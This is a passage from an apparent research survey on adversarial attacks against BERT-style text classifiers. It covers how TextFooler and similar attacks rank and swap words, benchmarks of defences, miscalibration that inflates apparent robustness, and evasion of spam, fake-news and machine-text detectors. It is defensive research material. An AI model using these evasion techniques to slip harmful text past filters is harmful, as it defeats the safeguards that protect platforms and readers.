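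If the deletion itself flips the label to $y'$, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label, $F_{y'}(x_{\setminus i}) - F_{y'}(x)$.

The filters in steps 4 and 5 let some bad substitutes through. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other", and "biking" became "motorcycle". The substitutes are worse without the sentence comparison in step 5. In a review that praised animated faces as "very expressive", the full attack replaced "expressive" with "affective", while the version without the comparison replaced it with "diction".

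Jin and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 texts from each of several collections. These are some of the results for BERT:

| Task | Average length in words | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News topics (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
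| Fake news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

The fake-news score combines attacks in both directions. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, and much harder to make it label a fake article as real. Someone trying to get a fake article past a filter needs the harder attack, so the filter may resist such attempts better than the 19.3% score suggests.

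### How much of the damage comes from the search

As with typos, a text has too many possible rewordings for an attack to try them all. TextFooler makes an average of 166 queries for a short film review, and it succeeds because it ranks the words by importance to choose which to replace first.

To measure the effect of the ranking, Jin and colleagues removed it and let the program pick words in random order, while keeping the share of changed words the same:

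| BERT's accuracy | MR | AG News | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 86.0% | 94.2% | 89.4% |
| Attack with importance ranking | 11.5% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| Attack with random word order | 68.3% | 80.8% | 59.2% |

When the attack changes words in random order instead of by importance, it does only 24% of the damage on MR, 16% on AG News and 35% on SNLI. The same kind of change, to the same share of words, is therefore far less harmful when it doesn't target the words that matter most to the classifier.

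Even the last row overstates the harm of random synonyms, because the program picks the position at random but still tries every candidate there and keeps the one that hurts the classifier most. Sun's "random" typos probably had the same flaw. A writer who prefers "film" to "movie" doesn't choose words that way, so accuracy on MR would probably be higher than 68.3% with randomly chosen synonyms, though Jin and colleagues did not measure this.

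Testing the altered texts on other classifiers is another way to separate the effect of the attack's search from the effect of noise. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a small convolutional network, close to its accuracy on clean reviews. Those reviews were hard only for the classifier that the attack had queried. On SNLI, where sentences average eight words and one substitution changes a good part of the text, BERT correctly labelled only 67.7% of texts made to fool one other network and 59.3% of texts made to fool another.

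### The 2021 benchmark

By 2021 there were many defences against word substitution, and nobody could say which was best. Each paper set its own rules for how many words an attack could change, how many synonyms it could try and how often it could query the classifier. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, put eleven defences through the same tests. They used BERT classifiers on AG News and IMDB, and three attacks:

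- TextFooler.
- BERT-Attack, which has BERT itself propose the substitutes.
- TextBugger, which in its original form mixes word substitutions with misspellings.

They limited every attack in four ways. The altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original. No word could have more than 50 candidate substitutes. The attack could change at most 30% of the words in a news item, or 10% in a film review, since the reviews are much longer. It could also make at most 50 queries per word of text, or about 2,200 for an average news item.

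These are their results for some of the defences, each attacked on 1,000 texts:

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 10.3% |
| Adversarial training | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% | 29.4% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 39.5% |
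| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 45.3% |

SAFER and RanMASK are smoothed classifiers, like the one in *CERT-ED*. SAFER makes its altered copies of the text by swapping in synonyms, and RanMASK by hiding words. During training, FreeLB leaves the words unchanged and shifts the numbers that represent the tokens in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. It then trains the classifier on the shifted numbers. The original method keeps these shifts very small. Li and colleagues removed the size limit and took more steps, and called the result FreeLB++.

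FreeLB++ scored highest under all three attacks on IMDB and under two of them on AG News. It also slightly improved clean accuracy. But on AG News under BERT-Attack, it scored about eight points below RanMASK and two below the original FreeLB. So the leading defence can change from one word-substitution attack to another.

### The 2025 benchmark

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, considered two datasets too few and used six, covering film reviews, paraphrase detection, inference and commonsense questions. They attacked the whole test set rather than a sample. They tested BERT, the related models RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and the newer BGE-M3.

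Wang and Lin used two attacks, TextFooler and TextBugger, with the default settings of TextAttack, a public library of attack programs. They had little choice of attacks because TextAttack included none published after 2020. They set no limits of their own on the number of changed words or queries, but they reported the average number of queries because they considered a classifier more robust if the attack needed more.

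Their eight defences fall into two groups. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT shift the numbers behind the tokens during training, as described above. The others restrain the classifier's confidence in some way. Label smoothing, for example, trains it to give the correct label a little less than full confidence. Training-time temperature scaling (TTSO) divides the classifier's internal scores by 10 during training, and TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's own variant of it. These are the results for DeBERTa on the short film reviews:

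| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 9.9% | 34.2% |
| PGD | 89.2% | 5.4% | 30.1% |
| FreeLB | 91.2% | 8.6% | 34.8% |
| TAVAT | 90.9% | 10.6% | 38.4% |
| Flooding-X | 91.4% | 6.7% | 35.5% |
| Label smoothing | 90.6% | 17.5% | 45.3% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 90.0% | 17.9% | 46.5% |
| TTSO | 90.3% | 47.8% | 56.8% |
| TTSO++ | 90.2% | 49.4% | 57.2% |

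The two temperature methods are far ahead here, and they also lead on the other sentiment, paraphrase and inference tests, but the differences are small on the commonsense questions. On one set of those questions, TextFooler lowered an undefended RoBERTa's score from 71.2% to 58.0%, and TTSO++ scored 63.0% under the same attack.

Wang and Lin credit the advantage of TTSO++ over TTSO to a temperature that adapts to each text. The temperature equals 10 plus half the entropy of the classifier's output, which measures the classifier's uncertainty. With two labels, the entropy is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so the temperature only varies between 10 and 10.35. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to matter much, and the difference of 1.6 points under TextFooler may be due to chance.

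The benchmark excludes prompted large language models because the ones tested were less accurate on clean text. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters classified 83.8% of the short reviews correctly, compared with 85.6% for BERT. This Llama model is small and dates from 2024, so the benchmark offers no evidence about classifiers built on current large models.

Neither benchmark contains natural noise, whether injected or left where the writer made it, and neither contains disguised spelling. TextBugger's misspellings come closest, but a program generates them and keeps the ones that hurt the classifier's performance. Li and colleagues state in their subtitle that they test defence against word substitution, so typos are outside their stated scope. Wang and Lin make a broader claim, calling TTSO++ highly practical for real-world applications. They base this on its performance under two attacks,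 from 2018 and 2019, and the few resources it needs for training.

### When the classifier misleads the search

An attack can fail because the classifier has no weakness near the input, or because the search missed one. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that missed weaknesses can account for nearly all of a high defence score.

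A classifier first computes a score $l_c$ for each label $c$, then converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A lower temperature pushes the confidence in the top label towards 100%, and a higher one spreads confidence more evenly over the labels. The top label stays the same at any temperature, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest. A classifier is miscalibrated if its confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

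Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a score 3 higher than "positive" for the review about contrived situations. At $T=1$ its confidence is 95.3%. Deleting "contrived" narrows the gap to 1 and lowers the confidence to 73.1%, while deleting "cast" narrows it only to 2.9, for a confidence of 94.8%. TextFooler therefore starts with "contrived". (These scores are invented.)

With $T$ set to 0.01, the gaps become 300, 100 and 290, and a computer rounds all three confidences to exactly 100%. Every word then has an importance of zero, so the ranking is arbitrary. Step 6 fails too, because a substitute that narrows the gap without closing it no longer lowers the confidence, and TextFooler discards it. The attack can't combine several small changes to flip the label, so it succeeds only if a single substitution does.

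Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature of an undefended DeBERTa classifier, which raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4% on the same collection of short film reviews and from 31.6% to 84.8% on AG News. The average rank correlation between TextFooler's importance rankings for the normal and overconfident classifiers was only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The score under attack tripled even though the two classifiers give the same label to every possible text. They therefore have the same accuracy on typos, learners' errors and disguised words, and the same worst-case accuracy.

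To expose the illusion, Raina and colleagues correct the temperature before they attack. They take a set of labelled texts and choose the temperature at which the confidences best fit the correct labels. They run the attack on this corrected copy of the classifier, then give the altered texts to the original. Since the copy and the original always agree on the label, a text that fools one fools the other. The results for TextFooler show which defences depend on the illusion:

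| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Under attack, temperature corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 89.0% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| No defence, temperature lowered | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 88.6% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi-AT | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

This can happen without anyone lowering the temperature on purpose. DDi-AT, a training method from research on images, uses gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to a fixed size. This step made these classifiers almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction. A developer who tried DDi-AT without the correction would have concluded that it triples robustness. But ordinary PGD, FreeLB and training on attack texts gave small gains that remained after the correction.

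Li and colleagues had run into a similar problem with SAFER. Its accuracy of 31.8% under TextFooler on AG News came from averaging the classifier's scores over the altered copies. When they counted each copy's label as one vote instead, accuracy under attack rose to 78.6%. Most copies vote the same way, so the output is close to all or nothing and again gives the attack little information to guide it. Li and colleagues thought it unfair to compare voting defences with others until there was a good attack on voting, and recommended averaging.

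Correcting the temperature also matters for the winners of the 2025 benchmark. Raina and colleagues had proposed training at a high temperature as a real defence. Training at a temperature of 200 raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler by eight points, from 18.8% to 26.8%, with the temperature corrected before the attack in both cases. Wang and Lin report a gain of 38 points for TTSO with the same model and the same collection of reviews, but they do not mention correcting the temperature when they describe the attacks.

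Much of the lead of TTSO and TTSO++ could be an illusion. Raina and colleagues observed that a network trained with its scores divided by 10 learns to make the gaps between them larger. If the developer then removes the division for use, the larger gaps produce the extreme confidence that disrupts TextFooler. Wang and Lin believe their method counteracts the illusion, and it may. The two experiments also differ in temperature and other training details. But the illusion can't be ruled out until someone repeats the 2025 tests with the correction.

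### What people make of the altered texts

A classifier's score under attack is valid only if the altered texts still deserve their original labels. If an attack changes "a good film" to "a bad film", the classifier should change its answer, but the benchmark counts that change as an error. Jin and colleagues checked whether the labels still applied, using two judges per task and 100 altered texts from each of two collections. People's labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time for the short reviews of films and 85% of the time for SNLI.

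Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger test with 378 participants. They applied nine word-substitution attacks to classifiers of film and service reviews and kept the altered texts that fooled them. Each participant first read five altered texts mixed with five unaltered ones and judged each text's sentiment, grammar and clarity, and whether a computer had altered it.

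Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore write that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. About 11 points of that is ordinary disagreement, which also occurs on unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 points. The differences between attacks are larger:

| How the attack finds substitutes | Altered texts that people labelled correctly |
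|---|---|
| A language model fills the gap | BAE 55.4%, CLARE 55.4%, BERT-Attack 71.1% |
| An evolutionary search combines changes | PSO 63.5%, FGA 84.2%, IGA 87.5% |
| A greedy search changes one word at a time | PWWS 74.8%, TextFooler 85.9%, Kuleshov 86.8% |

People did little better than chance at labelling texts altered by BAE or CLARE. A likely reason is that these attacks use a language model to choose words that fit the gap, and "bad" fits "a ___ film" as well as "good" does. It is therefore unclear whether a defence should keep the original label on such texts. TextFooler's rate of 85.9% does not differ significantly from the rate for unaltered texts, so this objection barely applies to the TextFooler scores in the two benchmarks, at least for reviews. It does make the BERT-Attack scores in the 2021 benchmark less convincing. The nine attacks did not include TextBugger.

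Participants also identified 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-altered and picked out about half of the changed words. They knew that some texts had been altered, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that an attack people can recognise is no real threat, because fake news or a phishing e-mail still has to convince its reader after passing the filter.

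That seems right for phishing but too strict in general. Someone who calls a stranger a "dirrrty" cheat doesn't mind if the stranger notices the spelling, as long as the insult is understood. Such text has to keep its label but doesn't have to look natural. For accidental noise, naturalness matters as a sign of whether people produce such text at all. Hardly anyone writes that a man "testify the ransom money" by accident, so a classifier's score on that sentence is weak evidence about how it handles real typing errors.

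### The case for these benchmarks

A common benchmark is still a great improvement on the earlier practice, in which each group attacked its own defence under its own rules. Li and colleagues used theirs to expose an unfair advantage that several defences had in earlier tests. These defences prepare for an attack with a list of synonyms, and their developers had tested them against attacks that drew on the same list, so readers of the original papers could not have known how much the scores depended on it. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker and the defender different lists, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 46.6% to 31.8% for SAFER, from 44.9% to 28.7% for a defence called DNE and from 39.0% to 28.2% for another called ASCC.

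The comparison is only reliable within a single benchmark, though. For undefended BERT on the short film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler is 11.5% in Jin's experiment, 3.9% in Wang and Lin's and 21.0% in Raina's. The last two experiments both used TextAttack's default settings, and their classifiers were almost equally accurate on clean text, but their results differ by 17 points, which is more than the gain from most of the defences. A developer who compared an undefended score from one paper with a defended score from another could find an improvement where there is none.

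Attacks are also cheap to run. They need only the labelled test texts that researchers already have, and Wang and Lin ran all their experiments on a single gaming graphics card. This makes it practical to test a defence on several models and tasks before paying to collect real errors.

The main argument for testing with a search is that it finds failures that random tests miss. In Jin's experiment, at least 57% of the short film reviews had a failure that TextFooler found when it ranked the words to replace, but missed when it tried them in random order. Purely random tests would probably miss even more. If one in a thousand permitted versions of a review fools the classifier, a test of 166 random versions will include one that does only about 15% of the time. A developer could run such a test, find few problems and release a classifier that a persistent spammer defeats within a day.

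TextFooler resembles that spammer more closely when the filter reveals its confidence, because the attack reads the classifier's confidence after every query. A spammer who learns only whether each message got through has much less information, rather like an attacker facing the voting version of SAFER, and may need many more attempts. For a filter that returns only a verdict, a low score under TextFooler shows that harmful rewordings exist, but it is a poor estimate of how often real senders will find them.

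## Whether training against one attack protects against another

A developer who uses adversarial training has to choose an attack to train on, usually without knowing how people will later try to fool the classifier. In the translation experiments, training on one kind of noise helped with another only if the two were similar enough. Attackers pose a further difficulty because they can choose an attack that the training left out.

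### Training on typos, testing on synonyms

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether training on unrealistic examples, which are quick to generate, can protect a model against realistic ones, which can take far longer. One realistic attack, which rewrites malicious programs and checks that they still run, takes about 45 seconds per example, 22,650 times as long as the unrealistic attack they compared it with.

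For text, the low-compute attack was DeepWordBug, which finds the words that most influence the classifier and alters characters in them. It might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attacks were TextFooler and PWWS, which both substitute synonyms but rank the words differently. TextFooler might produce "faintly executed comedy".

The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained it on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, on tweets labelled offensive or not, and on AG News. The undefended version had five passes through the clean training texts. The other versions had one clean pass and four passes through texts altered by either DeepWordBug or TextFooler. These are the accuracies on about 1,000 to 1,300 test texts per collection:

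| Collection | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Clean text | 83.68% | 5.49% | 12.22% |
| | DeepWordBug | 83.40% | 9.34% | 19.57% |
| | TextFooler | 80.49% | 17.72% | 27.51% |
| Tweets | Clean text | 81.04% | 11.56% | 18.45% |
| | DeepWordBug | 77.11% | 19.20% | 28.01% |
| | TextFooler | 78.47% | 43.21% | 44.95% |
| AG News | Clean text | 89.60% | 16.07% | 32.37% |
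| | DeepWordBug | 89.80% | 17.29% | 39.87% |
| | TextFooler | 89.90% | 26.14% | 45.72% |

Training on misspelled words (DeepWordBug) helps against synonym attacks in every row, but always less than training on synonyms (TextFooler). The TextFooler column exaggerates the difference, because one of the two defences uses that attack in training, while neither uses PWWS. Against PWWS, the gain from DeepWordBug training was 48% of the gain from TextFooler training for film reviews, 36% for tweets and 56% for news. Against TextFooler, the figures were 31%, 24% and 12%. The 12% for news is a gain of about twelve items in 1,000, which could be chance.

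Training against TextFooler worked about as well against PWWS as against TextFooler itself. Dyrmishi and colleagues take this as a sign that protection from one realistic attack generalises to others. But both attacks replace words with synonyms, so the result is weak evidence about realistic attacks that work differently.

The paper also understates the largest shortfall from using the unrealistic attack. It gives 16.94 points, the PWWS figure for tweets, but the shortfall on the same tweets under TextFooler is 24.01 points. It calls the effect on clean accuracy negligible, although accuracy fell by 3.9 points on tweets with DeepWordBug and by 3.2 on film reviews with TextFooler.

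Training on DeepWordBug examples never protected as well as training on TextFooler examples, even with 20 passes instead of five and newly altered texts in each pass. DeepWordBug also saves little time. It takes 0.15 seconds per text and TextFooler takes 0.7, so training on TextFooler is practical for someone who expects that attack.

### Botnets and malware

In two other fields, training on PGD, an attack that takes little compute, had different results. It protected botnet detectors against a realistic attack but barely helped a detector of malicious Windows programs. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, and a detector tries to recognise its traffic from numbers such as the bytes sent through each port. PGD changed these numbers freely and produced impossible traffic, in which, for example, the total number of bytes didn't equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection.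 Training on it still raised accuracy under the realistic attack to 100% on all three datasets, from 0%, 71% and 85%. The undefended Windows detector recognised 76.25% of the malicious programs that a realistic attack had altered. Training on PGD raised this to 76.83%, while training on the realistic attack raised it to 95.24%. Using 6,000 PGD examples instead of 1,500 made no difference.

### Direction and aggressiveness

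To explain the three outcomes, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where each attack moves an example. Represent an example by a list of numbers $x$ and its altered version by $\hat{x}$. The direction of the attack is the vector $\hat{x}-x$. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For the distance they define

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\hat{x})}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

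where $D$ is the ordinary straight-line distance and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest unaltered example that the model correctly places in the class the attack is aiming for. A value of 0.5 means that the attack moved the example half as far as the distance to its nearest real neighbour in the other class. The averages are:

| Data | Cosine similarity of cheap and realistic attack | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic | Protection from cheap examples |
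|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | partial |
| Tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | partial |
| Botnet Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | complete |
| Botnet Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | complete |
| Botnet Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | complete |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | almost none |

The paper concludes that easily generated examples help if they go in the same direction as the realistic ones and are about as aggressive. This fits the malware results, where neither condition holds, but it does not explain why the results for text and botnets differ. By both measures, the two text attacks match more closely on tweets than the two botnet attacks do on Neris, yet training protected the tweet classifier only partially and the Neris classifier completely.

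Dyrmishi and colleagues offer further explanations for these cases. In the botnet data, both attacks changed the number of bytes sent from port 443 more than any other feature. In the text data, TextFooler's examples were spread over a wider region than DeepWordBug's, which left parts of that region uncovered. Both explanations are plausible, but an account that explains each of the three fields separately is hard to disprove. The measure of spread is also a sum of distances rather than an average, so it rises with the number of examples as well as their scatter.

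The cosine similarities aren't really comparable either. For botnets and malware, $x$ is the detector's input features, but for text it is the output of DistilBERT's last hidden layer, which already largely separates the texts into two groups. Any attack that flips the label has to move a text from one group towards the other, so a typo and a synonym would probably get a high cosine similarity there even if they had nothing else in common.

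The malware result has another possible cause. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. PGD can't be run directly on a random forest, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran it on a separate neural network. The examples may therefore have exploited weaknesses the forest didn't have.

### Which attack is the realistic one?

Dyrmishi and colleagues count an attack on text as realistic if it keeps the meaning, adds no grammatical errors, keeps the letters of the text similar and doesn't look suspicious. Misspellings fail this standard. LanguageTool, a proofreading program they used as a check, filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful texts and 7.31% of TextFooler's.

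This standard suits an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, or a classifier that sits behind a spell-checker, but it doesn't suit accidental typos. A proofreading program also catches "recieve", which people write far more often than "faintly executed" for "poorly executed". For typos, DeepWordBug is the more realistic of the two attacks, although it imitates a typist poorly, since it targets the most influential words and can put a capital K in the middle of one.

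The labels are at least debatable for deliberate evasion. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) argue that synonym attacks are implausible on social media, because the writer would need to know the training data or the model's internals, or have unlimited access to its predictions. By contrast, anyone can write "Hilter" or put underscores between letters.

If misspellings are considered the realistic attack and synonym swaps the unrealistic one, the question is whether training on synonyms protects against misspellings. Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't test that. The nearest evidence is the experiment on scanned school essays, where training on TextFooler's output helped barely more than training on random character edits. Dyrmishi and colleagues' text results are best read as measuring how well training on letter edits protects against synonym swaps, whichever attack a reader considers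 realistic.

### Defences for detectors of machine-written text

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the 2021 benchmark, used a much more varied set of tests in *Iron Sharpens Iron*. They compared 11 defences under 16 attacks on classifiers that label a text as written by a person or by a machine. Nearly all the defences used the same multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa. The attack success rates cover only machine-written texts, so an attack succeeds when the detector labels one as human-written.

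Five of the tests show how much the ranking depends on the choice of attack:

- Mixed edits replace letters with look-alike characters, insert invisible characters and change capitals.
- Paraphrasing uses a program that rewrites and reorders whole sentences.
- TextFooler substitutes synonyms.
- A2T also replaces words with similar ones, but uses the detector's internal gradients to choose which.
- Human obfuscation replaces the opening of the machine text with an equally long passage by a person.

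| Defence | Mixed edits | Paraphrasing | TextFooler | A2T | Human obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.65% | 70.58% | 72.29% | 45.47% | 18.42% |
| Training on mixed edits | 4.58% | 54.65% | 70.76% | 37.45% | 22.19% |
| Training on paraphrases | 32.33% | 6.27% | 70.02% | 50.10% | 27.00% |
| TAVAT | 37.50% | 65.90% | 94.02% | 54.64% | 24.17% |
| RanMASK | 17.00% | 40.20% | 17.43% | 11.22% | 18.86% |
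| CERT-ED | 16.74% | 32.10% | 11.07% | 6.24% | 13.64% |
| RADAR | 18.76% | 2.08% | 14.46% | 8.58% | 16.26% |
| GREATER-D | 8.85% | 3.45% | 6.11% | 5.09% | 0.86% |

The second and third rows give the clearest evidence on whether protection transfers between attacks. Training on mixed edits nearly eliminates failures on those edits but does almost nothing against TextFooler. Training on paraphrases works well against paraphrasing but hardly affects mixed edits. A developer who tested either defence only against the attack it was trained on would find an attack success rate of about 5%, even though TextFooler fools the same detector seven times out of ten.

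RanMASK, the defence that classifies copies of a text with random words hidden, cuts the success rate of A2T from 45.47% to 11.22%. Under human obfuscation the attack success rate is 18.86%, slightly worse than with no defence. Despite the name of this test, its texts open with ordinary human prose in which nothing has been respelled or disguised, so the answer "human" is partly right. Hiding random words trains a detector not to depend on any particular word, which helps when A2T replaces a few of them, but there is no obvious reason why it should train a detector to disregard a genuine human opening.

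Another of the 16 tests, Typo-cogen, also has a misleading name. It inserts typos while the language model is writing, which influences how the text continues, then corrects them before the detector receives the text. So a good score on this test is no evidence that a detector can handle misspellings.

A defence can even help in one test and do harm in another, as TAVAT did. In the 2025 benchmark described earlier, it slightly raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on short film reviews, but here it raised the attack's success rate from 72.29% to 94.02%.

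### How GREATER-D did well on both

GREATER-D, Li and colleagues' own defence, had the lowest attack success rates for both A2T and human obfuscation. CERT-ED also did better than the undefended detector in both tests, but human obfuscation still succeeded against it 13.64% of the time.

GREATER-D trains against an attack called GREATER-A, which works like this:

1. A scoring network estimates how much each token of a machine-written text matters to the detector. It works from a separate open model, because the attack can't look inside the detector.
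2. The attack slightly shifts the numbers that represent the important tokens and looks up which words now fit best in those places. It keeps only words with the same part of speech.
3. It substitutes these words one at a time, starting with the most important token, until the detector labels the text as human or the attack reaches its limit.
4. If the label flipped, it tries to undo each change and restores the original wherever the label stays flipped.

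At every training step, the attack learns from the detector's current output, and the detector then learns from the texts the attack has just altered. The detector therefore never has a fixed set of attacks to memorise.

Whether the altered texts stay fixed during training seems to matter a great deal for transfer. GREATER-A only replaces words, but training against it lowered the success rate of paraphrasing from 70.58% to 3.45%. When Li and colleagues instead trained the detector on a fixed set of altered texts, paraphrasing still succeeded 34.08% of the time. This comparison is more informative than a ranking of finished defences because it changes only one part of the method.

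The defence is far from complete. GREATER-A itself still succeeded against the trained detector 46.08% of the time, down from 96.58%. Transfer also depended heavily on the underlying model. After training, paraphrasing succeeded 1.73% of the time against a larger version of XLM-RoBERTa and 43.40% of the time against ALBERT Large.

A bigger problem is that the success rate leaves out human texts. A detector that labelled everything as machine-written would score 0%, the best possible result, in every column, including human obfuscation. For English, Li and colleagues report neither clean accuracy nor how often each defended detector labels human texts as machine-written.

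They do give accuracy and F1 for German. Suppose half of the German test texts are human-written and F1 refers to the machine-written class. The two scores then determine the share of human texts that each detector wrongly flags:

| Detector | Accuracy, German | F1, German | Implied share of human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.30% | 75.36% | 60% |
| CERT-ED | 55.60% | 68.90% | 87% |
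| GREATER-D | 72.86% | 77.76% | 49% |

If those assumptions hold, CERT-ED labels nearly all German text as machine-written, which may also explain some of the low attack success rates against it in English. GREATER-D flags fewer human texts than the undefended detector, which suggests that its robustness doesn't come only from labelling more text as machine-written. But it still flags half of the human texts, a terrible rate for anyone wrongly accused. The German results may also not carry over to English.

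### Zéroe and noise left out of training

Eger and Benz had already measured in 2020 how training on each of several kinds of noise affects performance on the others. Their benchmark, Zéroe, shuffles letters, removes vowels, cuts off last letters, joins words, inserts symbols, makes keyboard typos, respells words by sound and swaps in look-alike characters. It also adds human errors from Wikipedia. Eger and Benz call these attacks, but they are noise processes, because the benchmark randomly picks which words to change.

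They tested RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT, on three tasks. For natural language inference, where guessing gives about 33%, its clean accuracy was 90.41%. These are some of the results with 20% or 80% of words as the target for alteration:

| Training noise | Human errors, 20% | Human errors, 80% | Keyboard typos, 80% | Inserted symbols, 80% | Look-alikes, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
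| None | 78.43% | 56.31% | 44.16% | 34.70% | 34.37% |
| Human errors | 87.67% | 84.06% | 61.76% | 40.91% | 35.37% |
| Keyboard typos | 82.39% | 69.52% | 79.82% | 48.77% | 36.04% |
| Inserted symbols | 78.32% | 60.81% | 52.26% | 80.76% | 39.08% |
| Missing vowels | 73.62% | 55.16% | 46.29% | 39.93% | 33.81% |
| Missing last letters | 73.50% | 53.18% | 44.75% | 36.18% | 34.26% |
| All except the one tested | 81.27% | 67.40% | 61.83% | 61.07% | 40.22% |

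Training on keyboard typos protects against human errors about half as well as training on human errors does, and the reverse also holds. Training on keyboard typos raises accuracy on heavy human errors by 13 points, compared with 28 for training on human errors themselves. Memorised misspellings probably inflate the 28-point gain, since the human errors come from Belinkov and Bisk's collection.

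Training on the wrong noise can reduce accuracy. With human errors at 20%, the model trained on missing last letters is five points less accurate than the model trained without noise, and training on missing vowels is about as harmful. Deletion was the most useful edit in the translation experiments, but there the program deleted a letter at a random position. A model trained only on words missing their last letter, or all their vowels, may learn that one pattern and little about missing letters in general.

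Training on the other kinds of noise, alone or combined, does not bring accuracy on text with look-alike characters much above guessing at the 80% level.

For inference, training on the noise used in the test raised scores by an average of 20 points (as a percentage of the clean score), training on a mixture of all the other kinds by 10, and training on a single other kind by 3. For grammatical tagging, the averages were 16, 4 and 1. A mixture is therefore a better choice than any one kind of noise if the developer has no idea what to expect, but a well-chosen single kind can work better. On human errors, training on keyboard typos alone beat training on the mixture of everything else at both levels. On test text with words joined together, training on the mixture lowered accuracy from 69.14% to 62.83%, while training on keyboard typos alone raised it to 73.39%.

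### When to expect transfer

Similar results appear in newer work on spam. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on some attacks and tested them on others. Robustness carried over almost completely to attacks of the same class, but there was a large gap for look-alike characters. The attacks had to survive delivery as real text messages, unlike many that exist only in a laboratory.

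A look-alike letter from another alphabet is almost invisible to a reader but can produce tokens that were rare in the classifier's training data. This may be why training on other edits protects so little against this attack. Protection seems to depend more on whether two attacks change the classifier's input in similar ways than on whether they look alike to people.

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) studies attacks that insert a sentence naming one of the model's possible labels. Training on one such attack cut the success rate of two of them from 21.3% to 1.3%, so the model had learned more than a particular wording. Training on character noise, however, lowered the success rate of character noise by only 5.8 points. A model has to learn to resist an attack before that resistance can carry over to other attacks, and Zéroe's large gains on its own noise don't guarantee that a model will learn this.

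Whether protection transfers also depends on the type of model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that give a text a score rather than a label. Training them on inserted content usually helped less against attacks that swap words or characters. But in reward models, which score a language model's answers, the same training transferred well to those attacks, even better than PGD training did.

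Studies with different tasks, models and attacks agree that protection is greatest against the attack used in training and usually carries over to similar attacks, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. Whether protection carries over to dissimilar attacks is much less certain. GREATER-D provides the best evidence for broad transfer, but it lacks the English false-alarm rates needed to judge that evidence, and its result for paraphrasing varied from 1.73% to 43.40% depending on the model. In all of these experiments, a program made or placed the alterations, so none measures transfer to text that people altered themselves.

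Leaving one attack out of training, as Eger and Benz did, is still a much better test than reusing the training attack. It works only if the held-out attack is not closely similar to any used in training. TextFooler and PWWS both replace words with synonyms, so if a developer trains on TextFooler and holds out PWWS, the score will poorly predict how the classifier handles typos.

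## Toxic comments: words disguised by the people who write them

People often respell words because a platform blocks comments that contain them. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) lists three motives for respelling: avoiding a filter ("Russ!an"), attracting attention ("brooooooo") and making a pointed joke ("democRAT").

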